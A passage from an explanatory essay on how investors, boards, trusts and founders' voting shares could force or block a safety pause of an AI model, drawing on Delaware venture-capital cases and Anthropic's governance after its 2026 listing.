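Suppose the invented company has $1.5 billion in cash and loses $300 million a month while the model is on hold. Its cash will last five months of a planned six-month pause. The chief executive finds a buyer for $1 billion of new preferred shares, but the sale needs the consent of holders of a majority of the 50 million existing preferred shares. The early fund owns 30 million of them, so it can approve or block the sale alone. If the fund is near the end of its ten-year life, it might consent only on the condition that the company release the model in month four. The company can't afford to finish the pause without the fund's consent to the sale, even though the fund has no right to veto the pause itself.

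The late investor paid nearly seven times as much for its shares and has no say. Large investors sometimes negotiate a way around this. Built In's *Founders’ Cheatsheet* describes lead investors who insist that any consent include their own vote, even if they hold a minority of the preferred stock. Both investors in the example would then have a veto. If one wanted to release the model and the other wanted to finish the pause, each could hold up the new funding, and the company might run out of cash while they argued.

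The same rights can also support a pause. An investor who thinks the model is dangerous could block borrowing for the data centre that would run it. Either way, a veto only has force when the company needs what the investor can block, so a developer with enough cash for a year can ignore most refusals.

A large investor may also be able to demand a public listing. NVCA's *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025) lets the holders of most of the shares it covers require the company to file for a public offering after an agreed period. The template agreement suggests three to five years, and the company has 60 days to file once the demand is made. The early fund could make this demand during the pause. This would be clumsy because the company would have to describe the unsafe model in its prospectus, and buyers might offer very little for the shares.

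### One person with two sets of duties

A partner at the early fund who sits on the company's board has to serve the company and all its shareholders when she votes as a director. When she signs a consent for the fund as a shareholder, she can generally put the fund first. She could vote for the pause as a director because it is best for the company, and the same day withhold the fund's consent to the funding for it because the fund needs to sell this year. The footnotes to NVCA's charter explain this difference and describe approval by investors' directors as a common compromise between a shareholder veto and an ordinary board vote.

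Courts can limit how a shareholder uses its veto. Georgetown, an investor in the database company Basho Technologies, used its consent rights to block other sources of funding until the company was desperate, then pushed through its own funding round on harsh terms. In 2018 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's company disputes, held that Georgetown had in effect taken control of Basho and breached its duties to the other investors.

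The early fund, with 30% of the votes, would face less risk from such a claim today. Delaware amended its corporate law in 2025, and an investor with neither a majority of the votes nor the power to choose most directors now generally needs at least a third of the votes to count as a controlling shareholder.

A company can also ignore a veto and leave the investor to sue. When the seismic survey company ION Geophysical issued notes without a preferred holder's consent, the Court of Chancery declined to cancel them because doing so might have made ION insolvent and the investor could collect damages instead. A developer that took an emergency loan during a pause without an investor's required consent could make the same argument. NVCA now offers optional wording that makes any action without the required consent void from the start, and Delaware judges have been much stricter where a contract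 includes such wording.

### Directors, observers and information rights

Investors without their own director may have a board observer. In a sample clause from Law Insider's *Common use of Observer Rights Clause in Contracts*, a venture fund's observer attends every board meeting and gets the same papers as the directors at the same time. The observer has no vote, and the company may exclude the fund's representatives. Observers usually don't owe the company a director's duties, although they normally promise confidentiality. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board for part of 2023 and 2024.

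Other large investors may have only information rights, which entitle them to accounts and budgets. In the example, the early fund's director would hear about the malware problem in March and vote on the response. An observer would hear about it at the same meeting. An investor with only information rights might not notice a problem until the summer, when the quarterly accounts showed less revenue than budgeted.

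Companies use the definition of "competitor" in NVCA's model agreement to keep confidential information from rivals. The definition excludes an investment firm that owns less than 20% of a rival and can't appoint anyone to its board. A venture fund with 5% of two AI developers could therefore receive confidential accounts from both. A strategic investor that builds its own models might receive neither, and NVCA advises caution with such investors in a footnote.

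Foreign investors may prefer less access. The agreement includes optional terms for US national-security reviews. These reviews can apply if a foreign investor gets a board or observer seat, or a say in decisions about releasing a "critical technology". If an AI model counted as one, a sovereign fund like GIC would have a reason to stay out of discussions about when to release it.

These rights typically end when a company lists its shares, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody. After that, a fund that once had a board observer would normally learn of a pause when everyone else did.

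### Anthropic's board before the listing

Anthropic's board had seven seats in October 2026, the month before its listing, according to loops. Common shareholders elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. Voting preferred shareholders elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, had four seats. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of them, and the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. If a board vote was tied, the chief executive decided, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

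The empty seat could have changed the result of a vote on a pause. If the three trust directors had wanted to hold a model back, and the Amodeis and Razavi had wanted to release it, the vote would have been 3–3, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have broken the tie in favour of release. With a fourth trust director who agreed with the other three, the board would have voted 4–3 for the pause. If Amodei had wanted a pause himself, the tie-break would have let him impose one with only two other votes.

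Investors had one director in either case, Razavi, and she couldn't start or stop a pause alone. She also couldn't represent both sides if the preferred shareholders disagreed, because she was the director for both the early backers and the funds that bought in May 2026, and she owed duties to all shareholders.

An earlier version of Anthropic's certificate gave the preferred director more power. Certain matters needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the preferred director. On a full board of seven, 61% meant five directors, so the four trust directors couldn't have approved one of these matters on their own. Four directors could have done so if they included the preferred director, assuming the ordinary majority rule also applied. She could therefore have blocked a decision with only four supporters, but not one with five.

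The matters themselves were in a confidential agreement. If they resembled NVCA's list, which is a guess, they concerned shares, debt and a sale of the company rather than model releases. The certificate in force in October had dropped the rule. loops thought the investors' rights agreement probably still gave the preferred director some powers, but that document wasn't public. The voting agreement, which might have bound the trust to choose directors in a certain way, and the agreement governing the trust weren't public either. loops expected that some of these might become public with the listing.

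### How Delaware courts treat a pause

An investor who sued the directors only because it thought a six-month pause was too long would almost certainly lose. Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Judges don't ask whether they themselves would have made the same choice.

An investor can overcome the presumption by showing that most of the directors had a conflict of interest. The directors then have to prove "entire fairness", meaning that both the process and the price were fair to the shareholders who sued. This test usually comes up in a sale or a funding round, where some shareholders get more than others. Delaying a product, by contrast, formally treats all shareholders alike, even if one is in much more of a hurry than the others.

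A fund's deadline alone may not create a conflict of interest. In *In re Synthes* (2012), shareholders alleged that the company's largest owner had pushed through a sale because he wanted cash. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, largely because he had received the same price as everyone else.

### Trados: preferred shareholders against common

Trados, a maker of translation software, raised venture capital in 2000 in the hope of going public. Its revenue grew every year, but too slowly for its investors. A partner at Sequoia, one of the venture firms on the board, told colleagues that Trados might become an attractive company but that Sequoia owned too little of it to do much more than recover some of its money. In 2004 the board dismissed the chief executive and began looking for a buyer. The board told his temporary replacement to consult two of the directors who represented investors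 before doing anything important.

A competitor, SDL, bought Trados for $60 million in 2005. Managers took the first $7.8 million under a bonus plan that the board had adopted to encourage a sale. Preferred shareholders got $52.2 million of their $57.9 million liquidation preference, and common shareholders got nothing. Without the bonus plan, the common shareholders would have received $2.1 million.

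A common stockholder sued, arguing that the board should have kept the company going. *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013) found that the board lacked a majority of independent directors when it approved the sale, so the directors had to prove the sale was fair. The judge criticised their process and some of their testimony, but they still won. Under the company's business plan, the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale, so its holders had lost nothing. *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Trados Transaction as Entirely Fair* (Berger, 2013), written by a lawyer whose firm had defended the directors, noted that the facts were common among venture-backed companies.

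The Trados bonus plan, which took 13% of the sale price, wasn't unusual either. Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried's *Carrots and Sticks* (2013) found that investors had paid founders and managers to cooperate in nearly half of the Silicon Valley start-up sales it covered. Those payments averaged about 9% of the price.

A pause could put the invented company in a similar position. It has nearly run out of cash when a buyer offers $2.3 billion for it. If the board refuses and waits for the last safety test, the model has an even chance of passing. The company would sell for $6 billion if the model passes and be worthless if it fails.

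| Holder | Sell now | Wait for the test (average result) |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and employees | $0 | $1.25 billion |
| Early fund | $300 million | $750 million |
| Late investor | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Total | $2.3 billion | $3 billion |

The late investor wants to sell, and the other two want to wait. *Trados* supports waiting, because the court said directors should try to maximise value for the "residual claimants", the owners who get what is left after fixed claims are paid. If the late investor's allies controlled the board and sold anyway, they would have trouble proving that the price was fair to common shareholders.

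But following the common shareholders' interests can also lead a board to take bad risks. If the model had only a one-in-ten chance of passing, waiting would be worth $600 million on average, far less than the buyer's offer. The founders would still prefer to wait, because a sale would give them nothing. Critics of *Trados* therefore argue that directors should maximise the value of the whole company.

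The 2025 amendments also made it easier for boards to protect such a sale. If most directors have a conflict, a committee of at least two directors without one can approve the deal, and a court will generally not overturn it if they acted in good faith and with full information.

### Benchmark v. Vague: one investor against another

The venture firm Benchmark invested $25 million in the credit card company Juniper Financial in 2000. The next year, CIBC, a Canadian bank, invested $145 million and gained preferred stock that ranked ahead of Benchmark's, a majority of the votes, and the right to choose six of eleven directors. Benchmark and the other early investors kept the right to vote, as a class, before Juniper created or issued any more stock that ranked ahead of theirs. CIBC could waive that right unless doing so would reduce the early investors' "financial or economic rights".

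By 2002 Juniper needed another $50 million, and only CIBC would provide it. To avoid the early investors' vote, Juniper planned to merge with a subsidiary it had set up for the purpose. The merger would rewrite the charter and create the new senior stock. The early investors' share of the company would fall from about 29% to 7%, and their liquidation preference from about $115 million to $15 million.

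Benchmark, an early investor in Juniper, asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to stop a merger that would create stock senior to its own. Noble (2002) refused in *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague*. Benchmark's veto covered the creation of senior stock but did not mention creating it through a merger, and Delaware courts don't read unstated rights into preferred stock. Selling the new shares after the merger did require the early investors' vote, but CIBC could probably waive that requirement. The judge also thought Benchmark had little to lose, because without the money Juniper would probably have collapsed and left the early investors with nothing. The ruling was upheld on appeal, according to Business Law Today.

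NVCA's current model charter closes this gap. Its protective provisions apply whether the company acts "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation" or by several other routes. The early fund in the example would therefore keep its veto if the company tried a merger, as Juniper did.

The case is still the closest of the three to a dispute over a long pause. Both sides were professional investors in the same company, and the one with more money to invest could rewrite the other's terms once the company couldn't raise money elsewhere. An investor who opposes a pause but can't stop it might do well simply by keeping cash ready until the developer runs short.

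### Moelis: a veto in a private contract

Ken Moelis listed his investment bank, Moelis & Company, in 2014. He then held 96.8% of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026), and signed an agreement that required the board to get his approval for most major decisions. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023.

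Richards, Layton & Finger's *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* (2024) reports that the Court of Chancery held much of Moelis's agreement with the company invalid in February 2024. Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company unless a statute or the company's charter provides otherwise, and the agreement was neither. Moelis could have had most of the same powers by putting them in the charter, where every shareholder could read them.

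The ruling alarmed venture investors, because many of their consent rights are in similar contracts. NVCA moved some rights into its model charter and made several of the company's promises subject to directors' duties. That summer, Delaware's legislature added section 122(18) to the state's corporate law. The section lets a company agree by contract to get a shareholder's approval before it acts, as long as the same term would be lawful in its charter.

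Governance Intelligence noted that the law didn't apply to the Moelis case itself. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision because the pension fund had waited about nine years to sue. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether the agreement was valid.

Section 122(18) appears to let a developer promise one investor that it won't halt training or release a model without that investor's consent. No AI developer is publicly known to have made such a promise. Other investors in a private company might not know about one, since the contract wouldn't have to be in the public charter. The directors would still owe duties to the company when they signed the promise and when they decided whether to keep it.

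### What changes in a public benefit corporation

Directors of an ordinary company can justify a pause as good for shareholders in the long run, and a court will normally accept that. A court is less likely to accept a pause if the directors say openly that they are putting something else first. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founder and the chief executive of Craigslist, who together controlled the classified-advertising site, had tried to restrict eBay, a minority shareholder and competitor, to preserve the site's public-service culture. The Court of Chancery struck down their plan because directors of a for-profit corporation can't defend a policy that isn't meant to benefit its shareholders.

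Universal owners can't demand much from an ordinary board either. A Meta shareholder argued in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* that the company's directors should consider the damage Meta did to the rest of a diversified investor's portfolio. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that one company.

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have more freedom, because they must balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic is a PBC whose purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity". In the earlier example of an invented company, a six-month pause left the owners about $40 million worse off but reduced the expected harm to the public by $10 billion. If that company were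 a PBC, its directors could give the reduction in harm as their reason for pausing.

The directors could probably also release the model. The law requires them to balance the three interests but doesn't specify how much weight each should get. A decision satisfies their duties if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, and if it wasn't so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board would very likely meet that standard if it read the safety report, discussed it and concluded that rivals would soon release something similar.

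The people whom an accident would hurt can't sue to enforce the balancing requirement, because the directors owe them no duty. Only shareholders can, and they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 2% was worth about $19 billion. Altimeter, Dragoneer and Greenoaks, which each invested $2 billion in that round, would have fallen well short even if they had sued together. After the listing, an investor needed only about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price.

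An investor who opposes a pause can use the same right, by arguing that the directors gave too little weight to shareholders' financial interests. The late investor in the invented company, with 20% of the shares, could sue over either decision but would probably lose. The ownership threshold doesn't apply to claims like the one in *Trados*, so a shareholder with a small stake can accuse directors of favouring themselves or another class of shareholders. Delaware courts have decided very few cases on the balancing duty, so they would have little precedent for a serious dispute over an AI model.

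The duty of oversight, which also applies in ordinary companies, may put more legal pressure on directors to pause. After the first of two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner, Boeing's board did not seriously consider grounding the plane. Shareholders claimed that the directors had never set up a proper system for monitoring safety, and in 2021 the Court of Chancery let the case proceed. It settled for $237.5 million. An AI developer's board that never asked about dangerous capabilities could face a similar claim. But the duty is to monitor risks in good faith and respond to warnings, so a board that carefully considered a pause and rejected it would have a good defence.

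### The split among Uber's investors

Scholars long treated venture contracts mainly as a way for investors to control founders. Robert Bartlett, in *Venture Capital, Agency Costs, and the False Dichotomy of the Corporation* (2006), argued that this leaves out conflicts among investors. Several funds usually invest in a start-up, often at different times, and their interests can conflict, as they did at Juniper. Terms such as antidilution and pay-to-play also determine which of them bears a loss.

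Pollman adds that people in start-ups often have overlapping roles, such as a fund partner who is both a director and an investor's agent. She argues that the resulting tensions can help explain why boards fail to supervise founders. Bartlett and Pollman give good reasons to expect investors to disagree over a costly delay, but neither studied a safety pause.

The best-known public split of this kind was among Uber's investors. In June 2017, after a series of scandals, five of them demanded that Travis Kalanick resign as chief executive. Press reports at the time named Benchmark, First Round Capital, Lowercase Capital, Menlo Ventures and Fidelity, which together had about 40% of the votes. Kalanick resigned within a day. In August, Benchmark sued to cancel three board seats he had gained the right to fill in 2016.

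A group of other shareholders then publicly asked Benchmark to drop the case and sell enough shares to lose its board seat. The group included Shervin Pishevar, an early Uber investor and an ally of Kalanick's.

Loyalty to Kalanick, or distrust of him, seems a better explanation of the split among Uber's investors than any calculation about discount rates. They didn't divide neatly by when they had bought or what they had paid. Benchmark and First Round had invested when Uber was tiny and Fidelity at a valuation in the billions, yet all three signed the same demand. Investors in an AI developer might likewise divide over whether they trust the chief executive's account of a danger.

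Uber is an imperfect comparison for a safety pause, though. Its investors were fighting over who should run the company, and nobody proposed withholding a product until it passed a test. Both sides also claimed to be protecting the value of their shares. In a dispute over a dangerous model, some investors might ask the others to give up money to benefit people who own no shares.

The five investors had no veto over anything Uber sold, but they could make it very hard for Kalanick to stay, and he quickly resigned. Investors who couldn't stop a pause might similarly try to replace the chief executive who ordered it. They would have a realistic chance at the invented company, where their two directors and the independent make a majority of the board. Their chance would have been much smaller at Anthropic, where preferred shareholders elected one director out of seven.

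## Anthropic: a trust, a founders' share and investors without votes

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its venture investors gave up the one board seat that preferred shareholders had filled. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The Founder LLC, a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders set up, controls the election of the other three. Amazon and Google together hold 28% of the shares but have no vote on any director. Investors who disagreed about a pause couldn't settle it by outvoting each other, because the decision would belong to directors they can't choose.

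### Five classes of common stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, while most listed companies have one or two. The table combines the descriptions in Anthropic's October prospectus with the board seats in the final version, as reported by Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, venture funds, founders and employees | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
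| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |
| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | None |

The general vote covers whatever goes to shareholders as a whole, including three board seats and shareholder proposals. The Class F share's votes adjust on each voting date so that they always make up 50.1% of the total, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If Anthropic issued a billion more Class A shares, the Class A holders would divide the same 49.9% among more shares.

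The founders have ordinary Class A shares too. After the offering each had about 240 million, worth roughly $20 billion at the $83 offer price and carrying 1.6% of the general vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. In its closing announcement, Anthropic (2026) put the number of Class A shares sold in the offering at 1.127 billion. The general vote therefore divides approximately like this:

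| Holder | Share of the general vote |
|---|---|
| Founder LLC | 50.1% |
| Founders' own Class A shares | About 11% |
| Investors who bought in the public offering | About 7% |
| Other Class A holders | About 32% |
| Amazon, Google and other Class N holders | None |

Nvidia, Microsoft and the five other companies that bought shares in the private sale alongside the listing also got Class N stock, so that purchase gave them no say in the general vote.

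### How the founders direct their share

Each founder has one vote inside the Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how the LLC votes its Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out that any four founders can therefore control a shareholder vote. Counting their own Class A shares as well, those four would have about 56.5% of the general vote while owning roughly 7% of the company. Some decisions need more than a bare majority of the founders.

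Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has one of seven votes on how to direct the share, so four of his colleagues could outvote him and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't one of the seven.

If the founders can't form a majority, the Class F share's votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, provided enough Class A holders vote. For example, six founders might split three to three on a shareholder proposal while the seventh abstains. If 70% of the Class A votes favoured it, the Class F votes would also split 70 to 30, and the proposal would pass. Public shareholders could decide a general vote mainly when the founders are deadlocked.

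Control becomes more concentrated as founders leave. With five left, three can direct the share, and with three left, two can. Another article from Financial Express describes the voting members as "continuing" founders, so a founder who leaves Anthropic probably loses their vote.

If the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 consecutive days, a further period of 450 days begins. When it ends, about 18 months after the number dropped below three, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Other events, such as the dissolution of the Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

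After that, Class A holders alone decide general votes, but the trust keeps its four seats. KSL reported that the board also splits into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. If one of the three general seats came up each year, public investors would need three annual meetings to replace all three directors, and the trust's four directors would still outnumber the new ones. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

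### Public shareholders want a paused model released

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model in February 2027 and holds it back for six months of testing, while nearly all its public shareholders want it on sale. Management and the board would decide when to release it, as at an ordinary company.

The shareholders could propose a resolution asking the board to release the model. If every Class A holder except the founders voted for it, it would get about 39%. If three founders also voted for it, it would get 43.5% and still fail. Even a resolution that passed would normally be only advice to the board.

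Investors couldn't replace the directors either. The founders choose three directors and the trust chooses four, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Class A holders can't change the result of an election "regardless of how they vote". A dissident shareholder would also have to wait for an annual meeting. Delaware's courts can order a company to hold one if thirteen months have passed since the last one, so a six-month pause could easily be over before anyone voted.

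Shareholders could sue, but directors who had studied the safety problem would probably win. The quickest response is to sell, which public investors can do the same day, although many earlier holders had to wait. Lock-ups last up to 180 days for most existing shares and up to 365 days for founders and holders of more than 0.5%, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

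Public investors could make a pause unpleasant for the people running Anthropic, but they couldn't end it. A falling share price would hurt the founders and employees and make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, though the company had enough cash after the listing that it wouldn't have to sell any soon.

### Amazon and Google disagree

Suppose Amazon wants the same model released because its cloud customers are asking for it, while Google is willing to wait because it has a competing model. This dispute is invented, and the two companies might well take the opposite sides.

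Neither Amazon nor Google has a vote to use against the other. Delaware law lets holders of non-voting shares vote on a few matters, chiefly charter changes that would damage the rights of their class. Amazon and Google could therefore vote if Anthropic tried to rewrite the terms of Class N, but not on a pause.

They can't acquire votes by converting their shares either. Class N stock generally becomes Class A only when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its entire 14.6% stake, the buyers would get about 10% of the general vote. The founders would keep their 50.1% because the Class F share would adjust.

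Google and AMD still have their contracts with Anthropic. Before the listing, Anthropic could ask Google for another $20 billion of financing if it met certain conditions. Google's $10 billion purchase in the private sale counted towards that sum, leaving $10 billion. AMD has a similar arrangement, with up to $2.5 billion still to come as it delivers and installs its chips. If a pause slowed those deliveries, the money would arrive later.

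These sums are small compared with Anthropic's cash. If Google had grounds to refuse its remaining $10 billion, Anthropic would lose less than a tenth of what it had just raised. Other contracts cover what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent, which would be much more serious for a developer short of money. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

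In May 2024, Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* asked whether Anthropic's structure could withstand pressure from Amazon and Google. Anthropic had then raised only $7 billion in a year, mostly from those two companies. It now needs their money far less but depends on their computers far more. In a dispute over the model, each company would have to persuade the board, which would have no deadline for answering. A board that wanted to continue the pause could ignore both companies unless one could withhold computing power.

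### The trustees want a pause and the founders don't

The trust can't halt training, block a release or dismiss the chief executive. Its trustees act through the directors they elect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* drew the same conclusion from the prospectus, and Anthropic had said much the same in 2023.

If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release and the founders wanted to go ahead, the trustees would start with the four directors they elect. These directors owe duties to the company and can't simply follow orders, but if all four were persuaded, they could outvote the other three and impose a pause. They could also dismiss Amodei if he refused to carry it out. This could happen within days, and the founders' 50.1% wouldn't help them, because the general vote doesn't cover those four seats.

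If the directors refuse, the trustees can remove them and elect others. This would probably take much longer, because the trustees would have to find people who were qualified, willing and free of serious conflicts.

The trust's board seat that was still empty in October could decide the outcome. Without a fourth trust director, the board could split three to three, and Amodei could release the model if he still has the tie-breaking vote he had before the listing. Zinner says that filling one of the trust's four seats also requires an additional approval. If someone opposed to the pause could withhold it, the trustees might not be able to get a majority on the board.

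The trustees have no money at stake, but their directors do. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings held 9,410 Anthropic shares through stock awards before the listing, and a charitable fund he established had expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. Hastings wouldn't profit personally from the fund's shares, so this is a weaker conflict than a personal investment of that size, but he might still care how much the fund can give.

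The founders have no ordinary way to replace the trustees. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for renewable one-year terms. They must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, so she would probably know about a new trustee in advance, but the notice doesn't give her the power to block the appointment.

Anthropic's founders could threaten to resign. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later under pressure from Microsoft, venture investors and its own staff. Worried investors and clients asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quotes a different answer from Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it designed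 the trust. Asked whether Anthropic might see something similar, she said, "Yes, I think we could."

Hadfield's answer seems more realistic now that the trust elects a majority of the board. But a mass resignation could lose the founders their Class F share. If five of the seven left and lost their votes by leaving, the process that ends the share would begin 90 days later.

The trustees may also never ask for a pause. Anthropic describes them as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, the trustees might step in over a scandal or mismanagement but accept the founders' judgment on whether a model is dangerous.

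### Who can override the trust

Anthropic designed the trust in 2023 as an experiment that it might need to correct. The trust would at first elect one of five directors and later a majority. Anthropic's executives chose the first five trustees. The company said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained board seats.

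*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that if stockholders could overrule or abolish the trust, it could protect safety only when they didn't much mind. Anthropic hadn't published the size of the majority they would need, so outsiders couldn't tell how likely this was.

Part of the answer came when a timetable became public, under which the trust would elect two of Anthropic's five directors from July 2024 and three from November. The critic called this encouraging but still worried about investors' power over the trust.

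*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later post on the same blog, supplies some of the missing numbers by quoting the certificate's two ways for stockholders to change the terms that protected the trust. One required approval from several groups separately, including half of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. The other required 85% of all votes, so anyone with more than 15% could block it. Both excluded non-voting preferred stock, so Google, which held shares without votes, couldn't have taken part.

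This made an investor revolt look much harder than the critic had feared, though not impossible. The critic also worried about a clause in the trust agreement that let groups of long-standing stockholders "enforce" the trust. Someone independent of Anthropic explained that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the rules. The critic welcomed this explanation but hadn't verified it.

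By October 2026 Anthropic's certificate contained no override, and the trust agreement still wasn't public. Then Mowshowitz read the prospectus and concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Class E stock fits this reading. It gives employees no money and no general vote, so its purpose must lie in the "limited matters" it covers, and the trust's powers are an obvious candidate.

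Ordinary Delaware law would make such an override difficult. A company's board normally must approve a charter change before shareholders can vote on it, and the trust elects most of Anthropic's board. A class of shares also gets its own vote on a change that would reduce its rights, and the trust holds the only Class T share. The founders and employees could bypass both obstacles only if the charter or trust agreement already contained a procedure for doing so. Libnanews reported that the Class T arrangement has its own conditions for amendment, which makes Mowshowitz's reading plausible.

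It remains unsettled how large a majority of employees the founders would need and whether they could reverse a single decision or would have to remove the trust's powers altogether. The length of the procedure also matters, because the trust's directors could impose and complete a six-month pause if it took a year, but could probably pause only with the founders' consent if it took a week.

If Mowshowitz is right, the power to undo the trust has passed from investors to the founders and staff. Employees would then be the only large group of co-investors, apart from the founders, with a possible vote on the body that could force a pause. Many joined because of Anthropic's emphasis on safety, but many also have most of their wealth in its shares. OpenAI's staff also held valuable equity when they campaigned for Altman's return.

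Anthropic's charter also sets out other ways the trust can lose its share. According to KSL, if the Class T share passed to someone who wasn't bound by Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. That requirement would protect the mission's wording better than it would protect how a new holder's directors applied it.

### How the founders got their majority

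The founders' majority is much newer than the trust. By 2026 Anthropic had sold so many shares to investors that Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The other six founders had roughly equal stakes. Without a special share, the seven founders would have held a small minority of the votes when the company went public.

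Delaware law requires a shareholder vote to add such a share to the charter, so in 2026 Anthropic's voting investors approved a share that would carry more votes than all of theirs combined. Their individual votes aren't public, but they would show whether the early funds and the late investors agreed despite having very different amounts to gain from the listing.

The investors' approval shows little about their views on safety. Those who wanted to sell had a strong reason to accept almost any structure that took Anthropic public. They may also have trusted the founders more than future shareholders. Amazon and Google already held non-voting stock, so they had less to give up.

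Anthropic warned new investors in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests and business performance", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. It said pursuing its public benefit purpose might mean delaying or abandoning opportunities. It also warned that the interests of the trust, the Founder LLC and individual founders might differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

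Because of these warnings, a shareholder who loses money when Anthropic holds back a model will find it hard to claim that the company hid the risk. But companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so a warning is poor evidence of what they intend to do. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's prospectus played down how much the company would give up for safety, because it wanted to look as normal as possible to investors.

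### The case for insulation

Anthropic's structure protects a pause from most of the pressures described in earlier sections. A fund that needs cash before its ten years run out can't replace a director. A supplier that wants to sell more computing power has no vote, however many shares it buys. Nobody can buy up the public shares and force a sale to a company that would end the pause. Anthropic itself said its structure makes unwanted mergers and attempts to remove directors harder.

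Spreading the founders' power among seven people offers some protection against one person's bad judgment, because four would have to agree before the Founder LLC could support or oppose anything. But the seven have worked together for years and left OpenAI as a group, so they may share blind spots.

The founders also have less to lose from a pause than one would expect from their fortunes. A pause that took 3% off Anthropic's value would cost each of them about $600 million on paper. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so about $480 million of that would come out of future donations and $120 million out of money they intended to keep. A founder might care just as much about the donations, especially one who expects them to save lives. But unlike a venture fund, none of the seven has to sell by a particular date to repay partners.

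Investors can gain from this too, and those who want a careful developer may reasonably prefer one they can't hurry. A board that has to defend every delay to impatient shareholders might release a model too early, and an accident would hurt the patient shareholders along with the public.

### The objection: founders instead of investors

The same structure also prevents investors from forcing a pause. Suppose the founders want to release a model that several large pension funds consider dangerous. The funds face the same 50.1%, and they can't win three of the seats or vote on the other four. The structure protects whatever the founders and directors decide, so its effect on safety depends on whether their judgment is better than the investors'.

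There are reasons to doubt that it always would be. The founders run the company that would have to pause, and each holds a stake of about $20 billion. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's central business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. People who believe that have a strong reason to keep going, and they can sincerely regard speed as part of the mission. Amodei promised on listing day to take as long as necessary, but the people who made that promise would also decide when to break it.

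The trust is the main check on the founders, and its strength depends largely on the size of the employee majority they need to overrule it, which is unsettled. If they need a large majority, the trust could restrain them in a serious dispute, but if a modest one is enough, they could probably overrule it whenever the staff supported them.

Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, counted only three companies that had ever given guardians of a mission power over their investors: Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Ben & Jerry's had an independent board to protect its social mission, but its owner, Unilever, had the final say over its chief executive. Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of dismissing the chief executive for supporting the company's political activism.

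Anthropic's trust is stronger in that respect because its directors can choose the chief executive. The article appeared in June 2026, before the founders' share became public. A veto by Wall Street has since become much less likely than one by the founders.

### Meta and SpaceX

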